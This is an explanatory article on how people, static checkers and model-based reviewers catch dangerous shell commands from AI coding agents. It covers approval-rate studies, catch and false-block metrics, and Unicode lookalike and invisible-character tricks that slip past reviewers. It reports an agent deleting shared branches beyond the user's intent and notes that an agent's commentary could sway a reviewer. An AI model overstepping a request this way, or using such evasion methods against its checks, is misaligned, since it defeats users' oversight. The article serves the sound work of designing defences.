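# Which risks in an AI agent's commands people can see, which automated checkers can see, and how to divide the review

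## What a person and a checker each see in an agent's command

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to do software work on someone's computer, such as editing files, running tests and installing packages. It does much of this work through shell commands, which are lines of text that start other programs. A shell command can also delete a folder or send a password file to a stranger, so most products include some kind of review before a command runs. The reviewer may be the user, a program, or both in turn. People and programs work from different information, and each can miss a danger that the other would catch.

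The shell is the program behind a terminal window. It takes a line of text, starts the program named in it, and passes along the rest of the line as instructions. For example, `npm test` starts `npm`, a manager for JavaScript projects, and tells it to run the project's tests. The operator `&&` between two commands runs the second only if the first succeeds, a vertical bar feeds one program's output into another, and `>` writes output into a file. Programs started by the shell normally have the same access to files and networks as the user.

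A language model cannot start programs by itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The model writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its inputs, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and returns the result. The model reads the result and writes its next call. A session can run through hundreds of these rounds. The harness usually has its own tools for reading and editing files, and it can check each use of them against a list of permitted paths. For everything else there is a shell tool, which accepts any command, so the harness has little more than a string of text to check.

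Reviewing an agent's commands is a different job from reviewing its code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A developer could read every line of a finished change and still not learn that one of the agent's commands had altered a settings file in their home directory.

### From proposal to execution

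Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent makes an edit and then proposes running `npm test`. What happens next depends on the product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its checks in detail.

The harness first checks a command against stored rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run without asking the user, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule requires the harness to ask the user. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If the user has stored an allow rule for `npm test *`, the tests run without further review.

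Even rule matching takes some static analysis, which means using a program to examine a command's text and structure without running it. Claude Code splits a chained command at its operators and allows it only if every part qualifies. It strips certain wrappers, so `timeout 30 npm test`, which adds a time limit, counts as `npm test`. It also has a built-in list of read-only commands that run without a prompt, such as `ls`, which lists a folder. `npm test` is not on that list. When Claude Code cannot fully parse a command, it asks for approval.

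Dedicated static checkers examine commands in more detail. The one in *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a command into a standard form, parses it into a tree, and scores it on the kind of program it starts, the files it touches, its match with known dangerous patterns, and any suspicious structure. The checker passes the command if the weighted sum of these scores is below a lower threshold and blocks it if the sum is above a higher one. A language model decides most cases in between. The file score depends on the kind of access as well as the path, so reading an ordinary system file scores lower than adding a line to it. `npm test` names no file and would presumably score low on all four criteria.

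A model-based reviewer is a language model that approves or blocks another model's proposed actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses one, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions. Claude Code first applies stored rules, then automatically approves read-only actions and edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick yes-or-no check, tuned to err towards blocking, and a slower check with written reasoning for anything the quick one flags. The reviewer receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's own commentary, which might persuade the reviewer to approve something it should block, and the output of earlier commands, which might contain hostile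 text. If the user asked for a bug fix, the reviewer would probably approve a command that runs the tests, because it fits the request.

With auto mode off, Claude Code asks the user whether to run this command. The permission prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the command and a line stating that it requires approval. The user can say yes, say yes and store an allow rule for `npm test *`, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval at run time in 15 of 21 production systems as of April 2026.

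A sandbox limits what a command can do without judging the command itself. The operating system restricts the running program, and every program it starts, to certain files and network addresses. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, `npm test` could write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved domains, but it could read most files on the computer. Some harnesses run commands inside the sandbox without asking for approval, and ask only when a command needs access to something outside it.

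### Text, structure and effects

A reviewer of `npm test` might work from the displayed text, the parsed structure or the observed effects. The text displayed in the prompt consists of the command and, above it, a description from the agent's tool call. Anthropic strips such descriptions from the input of the model-based reviewer in auto mode, so only a person sees the reassuring label.

The parsed structure is the tree that a static checker builds. Here it contains one command, with `npm` at its head and `test` as its only argument, and no operators, file redirections or paths. A person can read all of this off the screen, so the tree is useful mainly for longer commands. Zhong and colleagues recorded OpenAI's agent Codex wrapping a simple word replacement in several lines of error handling and verification, and the longest command Codex generated in their tests ran to 330 characters. A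 parser finds a redirection at the end of such a command as easily as at the start.

Observed effects are what the command did when it ran. After `npm test` runs in isolation, an effects report might show a new folder of test results, no other changed files and no attempted network connections. The command's text and tree can't show this, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` file assigns to `test`. Anyone who can edit that file, including the agent, can change what the same command does.

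Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that lists the files each command created, changed or deleted and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. In one of their trials, the agent ran a linter, a tool that checks code for errors and style. The list showed that the command had deleted two files, which the agent judged unusual for a linter, so it restored the earlier state. However, the command has to run before its changes can be listed, and some effects, such as a program reading a secret, can't be undone.

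None of this includes the user's request. The user remembers it, though perhaps not after hours in the same session. Anthropic's model-based reviewer receives it in the user's own words. Liu and colleagues' static checker receives only the command and some facts about the folders around it, without the request or the conversation.

### When a risk counts as legible

A risk is legible to a reviewer who can tell commands that carry it from commands that do not. To measure this, a tester collects a set of dangerous commands that carry the risk and a set of harmless ones with similar programs, lengths and tasks. The reviewer judges both sets in the same display and under the same time limit. The catch rate, *C*, is the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer blocks, and the false-block rate, *F*, is the share of harmless commands blocked. The risk is legible to that reviewer, for that display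 and time limit, if *C* clearly exceeds *F*.

A risk is human-legible if people pass this test using what the prompt shows them, in the time they spend on it. It is machine-legible if a checker (any automated reviewer) passes using the input it receives.

The subtraction matters because a catch rate alone is easy to fake. Take three imaginary reviewers, each with 50 dangerous and 50 harmless commands to judge:

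| Invented reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | *C* | *F* | *C* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Reads the commands | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

A reviewer who blocks every command catches every threat without distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. Some people review this way. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* draws on a browser game about approving agents' commands, in which 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five of the safe commands.

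Medical statisticians score diagnostic tests by the same subtraction and call the result Youden's index. In signal detection theory, psychologists similarly measure a person's ability to tell true from false separately from any general leaning towards one answer. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* applies this theory to false news. Researchers studying fraudulent email also need harmless messages for comparison. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, included genuine messages in a 40-item phishing task so that they could count misjudged genuine mail as well as missed fraud.

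"Clearly" here means that the gap is both larger than luck would produce and large enough to be useful. With 50 commands in each set, the attentive reviewer's 70-point gap has a standard error of about seven points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A reviewer who blocks 30% of dangerous commands and 22% of safe ones has a gap of eight points with a standard error of almost nine, so that gap could easily be chance. A very large trial could rule out chance for an eight-point gap, but the reviewer would still miss seven in ten dangerous commands. Legibility is therefore a matter of degree, and a tester who wants a yes-or-no verdict should set the required gap before looking at the results.

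The scores also depend heavily on how closely the harmless cases match the dangerous ones. If all the dangerous commands are deletions and all the harmless ones list folders, a reviewer can score perfectly by blocking every command that contains `rm`. The strictest match is a safe twin, a harmless case with the same request and the same command text as a dangerous one. A reviewer who receives only the request and the text has no basis for treating the twins differently, so *C* and *F* should be equal.

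Published results often give *C* without a matching *F*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for auto mode. It does not report how often the same testers refused comparable harmless commands. Because *C* − *F* cannot exceed *C*, the gap for these testers was at most 13.6 percentage points.

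### Four cases

With a person at a permission prompt and a static checker that receives the command alone, a risk can fall into any of four cases:

| Who can detect the risk | Plain example | What reveals or hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A command to delete every file on the disk | The program, its options and its target all stand in the text |
| The checker only | A download from a familiar-looking web address in which one letter comes from another alphabet | The letter looks right on the screen, but its character code differs |
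| The person only | The user asks for a clean-up of old branches, and the agent deletes branches on the shared server | The command is ordinary, and only the user knows that they meant the copies on their own machine |
| Neither | A routine build in a project that depends on a tampered package | The harm sits in a file that the build runs, and the command reads as it always does |

The branch example comes from Anthropic's log of internal incidents. (Branches are parallel lines of work in a project's history, and a team usually keeps shared copies on a server.) The tampered package is a scenario from Zhong and colleagues. The prompt shows only a harmless-looking build command, but the build script silently reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and changes the shell's configuration.

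These placements depend on the reviewers and the inputs they receive. Anthropic lists the branch deletion among the actions that auto mode should block, since auto mode's reviewer receives the user's words, the request was vague, and the deletion was irreversible. An effects report that listed a read of the SSH key could let both a person and a checker detect the tampered build. Reviewers can also miss risks in the top row. Players of the scalex.dev game approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands.

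### What legibility is not

Severity is the size of the harm if the command runs. To compare real sessions, Anthropic graded severity from 0, for harm such as overwriting a scratch file, through 7, for deleting rows from a production database, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. The grades don't measure how easily anyone would notice the command. For example, pushing code to a server can be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, and a prompt that shows only the command may not show which kind of repository it is.

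A command can be easy to read without showing what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which anyone can read in a second but which authorises whatever the script contains. The long Codex command for replacing a word is tiresome to read but does only what the user asked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* draws the same lesson from earlier research on permission prompts, which found that displaying a request does not ensure that users understand it. A better layout can help when the danger is somewhere in the command's text, but not when it is inside a script such as `setup.py`.

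A risk can also be illegible at the prompt and still be discoverable. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. In one, the command started a compiled program with no source code available. Claude Code took the program apart, found cause for concern and asked the user before going on. In another, GitHub's agent Copilot read the packaging scripts first and noticed what they would delete. An expert with an hour and access to the files could do the same. A developer who glances at one line before clicking could not, which is why the definition specifies the display and the time. The expert's findings also show what a richer display could add to the prompt.

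### Two hard cases

Two commands from the scalex.dev game are hard cases for the definition. One is `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes the folder `dist/` and everything in it without asking for confirmation. That folder usually holds build output that the next build recreates, and developers often clear it before building. Players blocked the command 45% of the time.

This command is harmless by the definition, so the 45% counts towards the false-block rate. The players blocked about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, a gap of some 43 points. That figure is rough, because the destructive category includes more than deletions and the comparison uses only one harmless command. It still suggests that many players distinguished deleting a build folder from deleting a whole disk, while nearly half reacted to how the command looked. A rule that blocked every `rm -rf` would do worse, because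 *C* and *F* would both be 100%.

A parser can easily identify the path a command would delete. In one of its modes, Claude Code runs `rm` on paths inside the project without prompting, but still prompts before removing the disk's root or the home directory. It is harder to tell whether `dist/` holds only build output. Wang and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't know whether deleting all the `.tmp` files in a project is safe without understanding the user's project and way of working, which no list of forbidden operations contains. If somebody keeps handwritten files in `dist/`, the same command should be classed as dangerous.

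The other command, `cat ~/.zshrc`, prints a shell profile, the file of personal settings that the shell loads when it starts. No command in the game divided players more, and 45.9% approved it. Many developers store API keys in this file, which work like passwords for online services, so printing it discloses their credentials to the agent, but many others keep nothing secret there.

No player's answer was right or wrong, because the game did not specify whose profile it was. Suppose 1,000 developers receive this command and 400 of them have keys in the file. If reviewers see only the text and block it as often as the players did, they will stop about 54% of the 400 dangerous reads and about 54% of the 600 harmless ones. Even alert reviewers cannot detect the risk from the text alone.

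The file's owner, by contrast, can answer correctly from the same two words if they remember what they put there. A checker might too, if it could search the file for strings shaped like keys. scalex.dev recommends refusing agents direct access to the file. That may well be good policy, since a leaked key usually does more harm than a refused read. But a blanket refusal blocks harmless reads along with dangerous ones, so a perfect catch rate under that policy would not show that anyone had recognised a secret.

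## How often people catch dangerous commands

Unlike a blanket refusal, a permission prompt works only if someone reads it. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, most people approved a plainly dangerous command that appeared during other work. Players of the scalex.dev game, who were looking for dangerous commands, did far better. Most of the evidence about everyday use comes from surveys and approval rates, which don't show how many dangerous commands people let through.

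### One dangerous prompt in a session

Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers, whom it describes as developers in its results chart, through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous. The command was approved by 910 testers and refused by 143.

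With a sample this large, chance could shift the 13.6% catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, which suggests the danger was usually detectable. But Anthropic does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the dangers were.

It is less clear how well the figure applies to developers doing their own work. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so 13.6% may overstate how well developers do. But these testers had no files of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that the test machine was disposable. Someone who approves a disk wipe there might still refuse it on their own laptop. Anthropic published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

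Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and the drop may not be due to fatigue. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

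Claude Code users reject 3% of all permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often (the study doesn't report this), those who had already seen 50 prompts were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects, where users had their own work at stake. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used a model to grade the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people doing risky work may be more likely to keep manual approval on. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

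### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced a game in which a player has 60 seconds to approve or deny an imaginary agent's commands. The player loses points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command, and the game freezes for a couple of seconds after either mistake. People made about 409,000 decisions in some 40,000 plays, or roughly ten decisions per play and six seconds per decision.

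The average player missed about one threat in three, but the rate varied a good deal with the kind of threat:

| Kind of threat | Example | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine | Adding a job that the computer will run on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Installing a package whose name imitates a popular one | 33.4% |
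| Reaching outside the project | Printing a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players approved credential reads and similar commands three times as often as obviously destructive ones. Many developers would recognize a disk-wiping command from jokes and warnings. A command that prints credentials differs from one that prints a readme file only in its path. To catch it, a player has to know what programs keep at that path and remember it within a few seconds.

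Of the game's 37 threats, players missed `npm run analyze` most often, approving it 64.7% of the time. Like `npm test`, it runs a script stored in the project. The game displayed that script in the agent's log just above the prompt, including the part that sent data to an outside server. Three threats in the game worked this way. Players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks in the same category. Displaying the evidence was evidently not enough, perhaps because players skipped the log or didn't have time to work out what it meant.

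Players also blocked many harmless commands. Besides the 45% who refused to clear a build folder, 59% refused a command that told `npm` to fetch packages from a company's internal server, and 43% refused one that stopped a program occupying a network port. scalex.dev picked these examples because players often blocked them, so harmless commands in general were blocked less often than these figures suggest. Some of the refusals were also sensible. A player can't tell whether the internal server really belongs to the company, though an employee probably could.

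At the other extreme, 7% of players approved everything. scalex.dev also found that, among players who didn't block everything, miss rates fell over the first few commands of a game and rose again towards the end. The write-up treats the rise as a sign of fatigue but also suggests that players may have been rushing to beat the clock. Rushing seems at least as likely, since a game lasts only a minute.

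### Why the two catch rates differ

The game's players caught about 88% of the obviously destructive commands, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones, but the two groups had quite different tasks. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were supposed to find them. The game also told players immediately when they were wrong. The testers had a coding task to finish and encountered one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

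So the game is better evidence of how well people recognise dangerous commands when they are looking for them, and Anthropic's study of how well they notice them when they are not. Neither isolates the effect of how often threats appear, because too much else differed, including the commands. The players had also chosen a game about security, and anyone who played twice could have remembered some answers.

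*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a calmer test with a similar share of bad actions. In one arm of the study, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by an assistant that handled email, travel and payments. Seven of the actions, or 39%, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the requested actions, so their catch rate exceeded their false-block rate by about 54 points. They read plain-language descriptions instead of shell commands and spent around eight seconds on each action. With bad actions this common, these participants did much better than Anthropic's testers.

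### Rare targets

People tend to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues were the first in visual cognition to study the effect, and later experiments found it in airport screeners and drivers. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that in some laboratory searches, the miss rate rose from 10% to 30% or 40% when experimenters made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

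The closest parallel to Anthropic's swapped prompt comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

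This was not a perfect comparison either, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But they missed fewer cancers there than when they believed that real patients depended on them, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain the misses. The result also makes it less likely that Anthropic's testers would have caught nearly everything if the files had been their own.

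Dangerous commands may be much rarer than 1% of prompts. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from millions of searches to study extremely rare targets. In a game about illegal items in luggage, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

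One explanation is that people require more evidence before they report something they rarely see. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity strongly affected how much evidence people required, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from everything else. Requiring more evidence lowers the catch rate but also tends to lower the false-block rate. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although this difference could be due to chance.

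The command studies fit this pattern. Game players, who saw a threat in about one of every three commands, blocked many harmless ones. Claude Code users encounter danger far less often and reject almost nothing. If the two groups differ mainly in their threshold for rejecting a command, many developers who approve a dangerous command would recognise the danger if asked directly whether it was safe.

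Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) favour a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, tracked when the participants' minds wandered, and linked most misses of rare targets to those lapses. A warning that danger is likely might lower someone's threshold for flagging a command, but it would not help much if they had already stopped paying attention.

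These findings may not fully apply to permission prompts. The experiments mostly used images, and finding a faint shape in an X-ray is different from understanding a line of text. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported larger threshold shifts, possibly because journals favoured dramatic results. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Developers don't get that feedback after approving a command, but they do see the work carry on as normal hundreds of times, which may have much the same effect.

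The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including paired searchers and enforced delays, and reports that only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection. The bursts also produced more false alarms. For permission prompts, the equivalent would be a run of planted test commands, and users would probably reject harmless commands more often.

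### Repeated prompts

Habituation is a weaker response to something that keeps happening. Unlike the low-prevalence effect, it depends on how often the prompt appears, whether or not the danger is rare. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* used brain imaging to study habituation to security warnings. The corresponding change in the brain is repetition suppression, in which neurons respond less to a stimulus as it repeats. According to research cited in *When information security depends on font size*, people can even become habituated to a warning they have never seen if it resembles ones they have. This is a problem for permission prompts, since a harness normally uses the same frame and buttons for a test run and a disk wipe.

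For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

Habituation would explain why Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session. It can't easily explain why 83% of them approved the dangerous command early on, unless they brought the habit from other work. The share who caught the command fell from 17% to 5%, which is a large relative drop, but most of the misses would have happened without it. Shorter sessions and regular breaks would therefore not be enough to make manual review reliable.

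Prompts can still slow people down. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports two laboratory experiments on mobile payments. In the first, people took longer to respond when a fraud warning appeared, especially at a medium level of risk. The delay suggests that the warnings interrupted a habit, although slower decisions aren't necessarily better.

A harness that asks for approval more often could be less safe if attention runs down with use. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows how this can happen in a model of a reviewer who tires. Each extra prompt gives the reviewer another chance to stop a dangerous command but leaves less attention for later prompts, and past a certain point the loss outweighs the gain. This result was calculated for an assumed reviewer rather than measured in people, so a product designer can't use it to find where that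 point lies.

### What developers report

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's experiment suggests. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look for one detail, such as the file a command names. Most said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and with unexpected requests (63.6%).

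Giving deletions extra scrutiny is a reasonable policy, but it only works if people notice that a request is a deletion. Someone who has stopped reading the requests will treat a deletion like any other. The testers' low catch rate makes it doubtful that the policy works as well in practice as people believe, though the two studies had different participants.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* examined whether developers who carefully review an agent's code also carefully review its actions. It surveyed 203 developers about both, covering seven types of action. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Across all respondents, frequent approval without close review was most common for access to the internet and other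 outside services (36%) and least common for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may rely instead on watching the agent's output and interrupting it, which 57% of the sample said they did, so the difference does not show that awareness makes people careless. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or reads of sensitive files without close review.

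One type of action is enough to count toward the 61%, so the figure would include a developer who lets the agent browse the web freely but studies every deletion. The survey had no question about stored allow rules. According to its discussion of limitations, approving familiar or low-risk actions without close review can be reasonable. The responses describe habits and don't show how many of the approvals were mistakes.

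### What a 97% approval rate means

Usage records don't depend on self-report. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, users approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample of command-line sessions (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*). Anthropic and Amazon both treat such figures as a sign of prompt fatigue, and both published them while promoting an automated alternative.

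Approval rates leave out much of what agents do, because they count only actions that triggered a permission prompt. Kiro asked for permission before only 15.8% of tool calls, and 13.4% of sessions began with approvals switched off. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written an allow rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt.

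Nor does a high approval rate prove that people aren't reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve those. (The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't say yes to everything.) The arithmetic shows how little the rate reveals. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, with *C* and *F* again standing for the catch rate and the false-block rate. Then:

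approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *C*)

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who blocks every dangerous prompt and nothing else, approves 99.9% of prompts, while someone who always says yes approves 100%. If a reviewer goes from catching no dangerous prompts to catching all of them, and still blocks the same share of safe ones, their approval rate falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Real users, who approve 97%, reject far more prompts than the perfect reviewer would. Many of their rejections presumably have nothing to do with security, such as when the agent has misunderstood the task or is about to waste time.

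The same assumption, that 1 in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, gives a rough idea of what manual review achieves. The figure is invented, since nobody has published a reliable count of dangerous prompts in ordinary use. Out of a million prompts, 1,000 would be dangerous. If people catch 13.6% of them, they stop 136 and approve 864. If they reject 3% of all prompts, they make 30,000 rejections in total, so about 1 rejection in 220 stops a dangerous command.

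Changing the assumptions moves the answer a long way, even with the rejection rate held at 3%:

| Dangerous prompts | Catch rate | Rejections for each danger stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6%, as in Anthropic's study overall | About 220 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5%, as after 50 or more prompts | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88.3%, as for obvious destruction in the game | About 34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | About 2,200 |

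At the rate in the first row, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would get a dangerous command about every ten working days. With a 13.6% catch rate, they would stop one roughly every 74 working days and approve about six others in between. Unless one of those six did visible damage, the developer would have little reason to think their reviewing had failed.

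## Lookalike, invisible and encoded characters

Reading more carefully would help people catch many of the dangerous commands they approve, but not commands whose characters differ from what the screen seems to show.

Unicode, the standard for almost all modern text, gives each character a number called a code point, and a font determines how the character looks on screen. The Latin letter a (U+0061) and the Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) have different code points, but most fonts draw them identically. A folder can therefore hold one file named `data` and another named `dаta`, with a Cyrillic second letter. The names look the same to a person, but a command that deletes one file will leave the other in place.

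The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, learned that careful reviewers can miss such a swap. In *detecting malicious unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's maintainer reports that contributor James Fuller replaced one letter of a web address with a lookalike during a larger clean-up of scripts. Fuller then revealed that no reviewer had noticed and none of the project's automatic checks had flagged it. The maintainer reproduced a similar swap on the code-hosting site GitHub, which marked the text as changed but showed two letters that looked the same. This single demonstration doesn't give a catch rate, but it does show that an automated checker must examine code points to detect a lookalike.

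### Comparing lookalike strings

The Unicode Consortium, which maintains Unicode, publishes a method for deciding whether two strings look alike. It appears in Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The method reduces each string to a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match:

1. Put the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen, and flip any brackets that the screen would flip. This matters only for text with right-to-left writing or direction controls.
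2. Split each accented letter into a plain letter and a separate accent, because Unicode allows both forms.
3. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
4. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, which stands for a group of characters that look alike. A published data file lists the prototypes.
5. Split accented letters again, in case the replacements introduced new ones.

For the two spellings of "data", only the fourth step changes anything:

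| | All Latin | Cyrillic second letter |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | data | dаta |
| Code points | U+0064, U+0061, U+0074, U+0061 | U+0064, U+0430, U+0074, U+0061 |
| Skeleton | data | data |
| Scripts used | Latin | Latin and Cyrillic |
| Script shared by every letter | Latin | None |

The strings are confusable because their code points differ but their skeletons match. The data file covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Its groupings are approximate because two letters can look identical in one font and different in another. The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons as cleaned-up text. A harness that replaced a Russian file name with its skeleton would run the command on a different file, or on none.

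The comparison needs a second string, and for an agent's command the obvious candidates are the web addresses, package names and files the project already uses. If a project regularly downloads from `data.example`, a checker can flag the first command that names `dаta.example`. This doesn't work when the project has never used either address, because the checker has no known address to compare with the new one.

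Mixed-script detection checks a single string by looking up which scripts each character belongs to and testing whether any one script covers them all. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script. No script covers all four letters of `dаta`, so it fails the test.

However, some words can be spelled entirely in lookalikes from another script. The standard's example is "scope", which has an all-Cyrillic lookalike that passes the test. Lookalikes also exist within one script. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) describes a fraud from July 2000 that used the address paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l. Skeleton comparison can catch both kinds if the genuine name is on the checker's list.

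### Harmless text in other scripts

Ordinary commands often mix writing systems. For example, `cat отчёт.txt` prints a file whose name is Russian for "report", while `cat` and `.txt` are in Latin letters. A checker that tested the whole line for mixed writing systems would flag every such command.

Technical Standard 55, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), has a narrower test for names in programs. It splits a name into chunks at underscores and certain changes between capital and small letters, then tests each chunk. The name `HTTPЗапрос`, which means "HTTP request", splits into a Latin chunk and a Cyrillic one, and both pass. The test flags a chunk that mixes scripts only if it could be mistaken for a word in a single script, so an obvious mixture such as `Δt` also passes. A command checker would also have to split file names at dots and slashes, which the standard's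 rules don't do.

Typing mistakes will cause some of the remaining alarms. A programmer who switches keyboard layouts halfway through a name can leave one Latin letter in a Russian word. The warning is still useful, because the computer will treat the misspelled name as a different one, and the programmer may not be able to see the difference on the screen.

A simpler check would highlight every character that resembles an English letter. The Unicode Consortium advises against this because people who write in other scripts would see so many false alarms that they would turn the check off. They are also the people most likely to run into lookalikes by accident. Searching for words that have a lookalike in another script would also cause many false alarms, because many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words have one. Context can help with web addresses, since an all-Cyrillic lookalike of "circle"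 is unremarkable under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic domain, but suspicious under .com.

The curl project uses a stricter automatic check, which rejects everything outside ASCII (basic English letters, digits and punctuation) except for a short list of permitted characters and files. This was practical because nearly all of curl's text was already ASCII, and the developers rewrote most of the rest. In a project full of Russian file names, the same rule would very often block harmless text. It also would not catch paypaI.com, where a capital I replaces the l, because both letters are ASCII.

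### Invisible and reordering characters

A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen. If someone puts one in the middle of `data`, a person sees the same word, but a program receives five characters instead of four. Invisible characters like this are easier to check for than lookalikes because Unicode labels the characters that software may normally leave undisplayed, so a checker can search for the label without comparing how characters look.

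Some languages need these characters. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero-width non-joiner, which stops two letters from connecting. Without it, the word becomes the name Behrooz. The usual Sinhala spelling of Sri Lanka needs a similar character. A checker that blocked all such characters would reject correctly spelled file names, so Technical Standard 39 lists the letter sequences in which they may appear. A non-joiner inside the English word "Version" has no visible effect, so a checker could reasonably warn about it.

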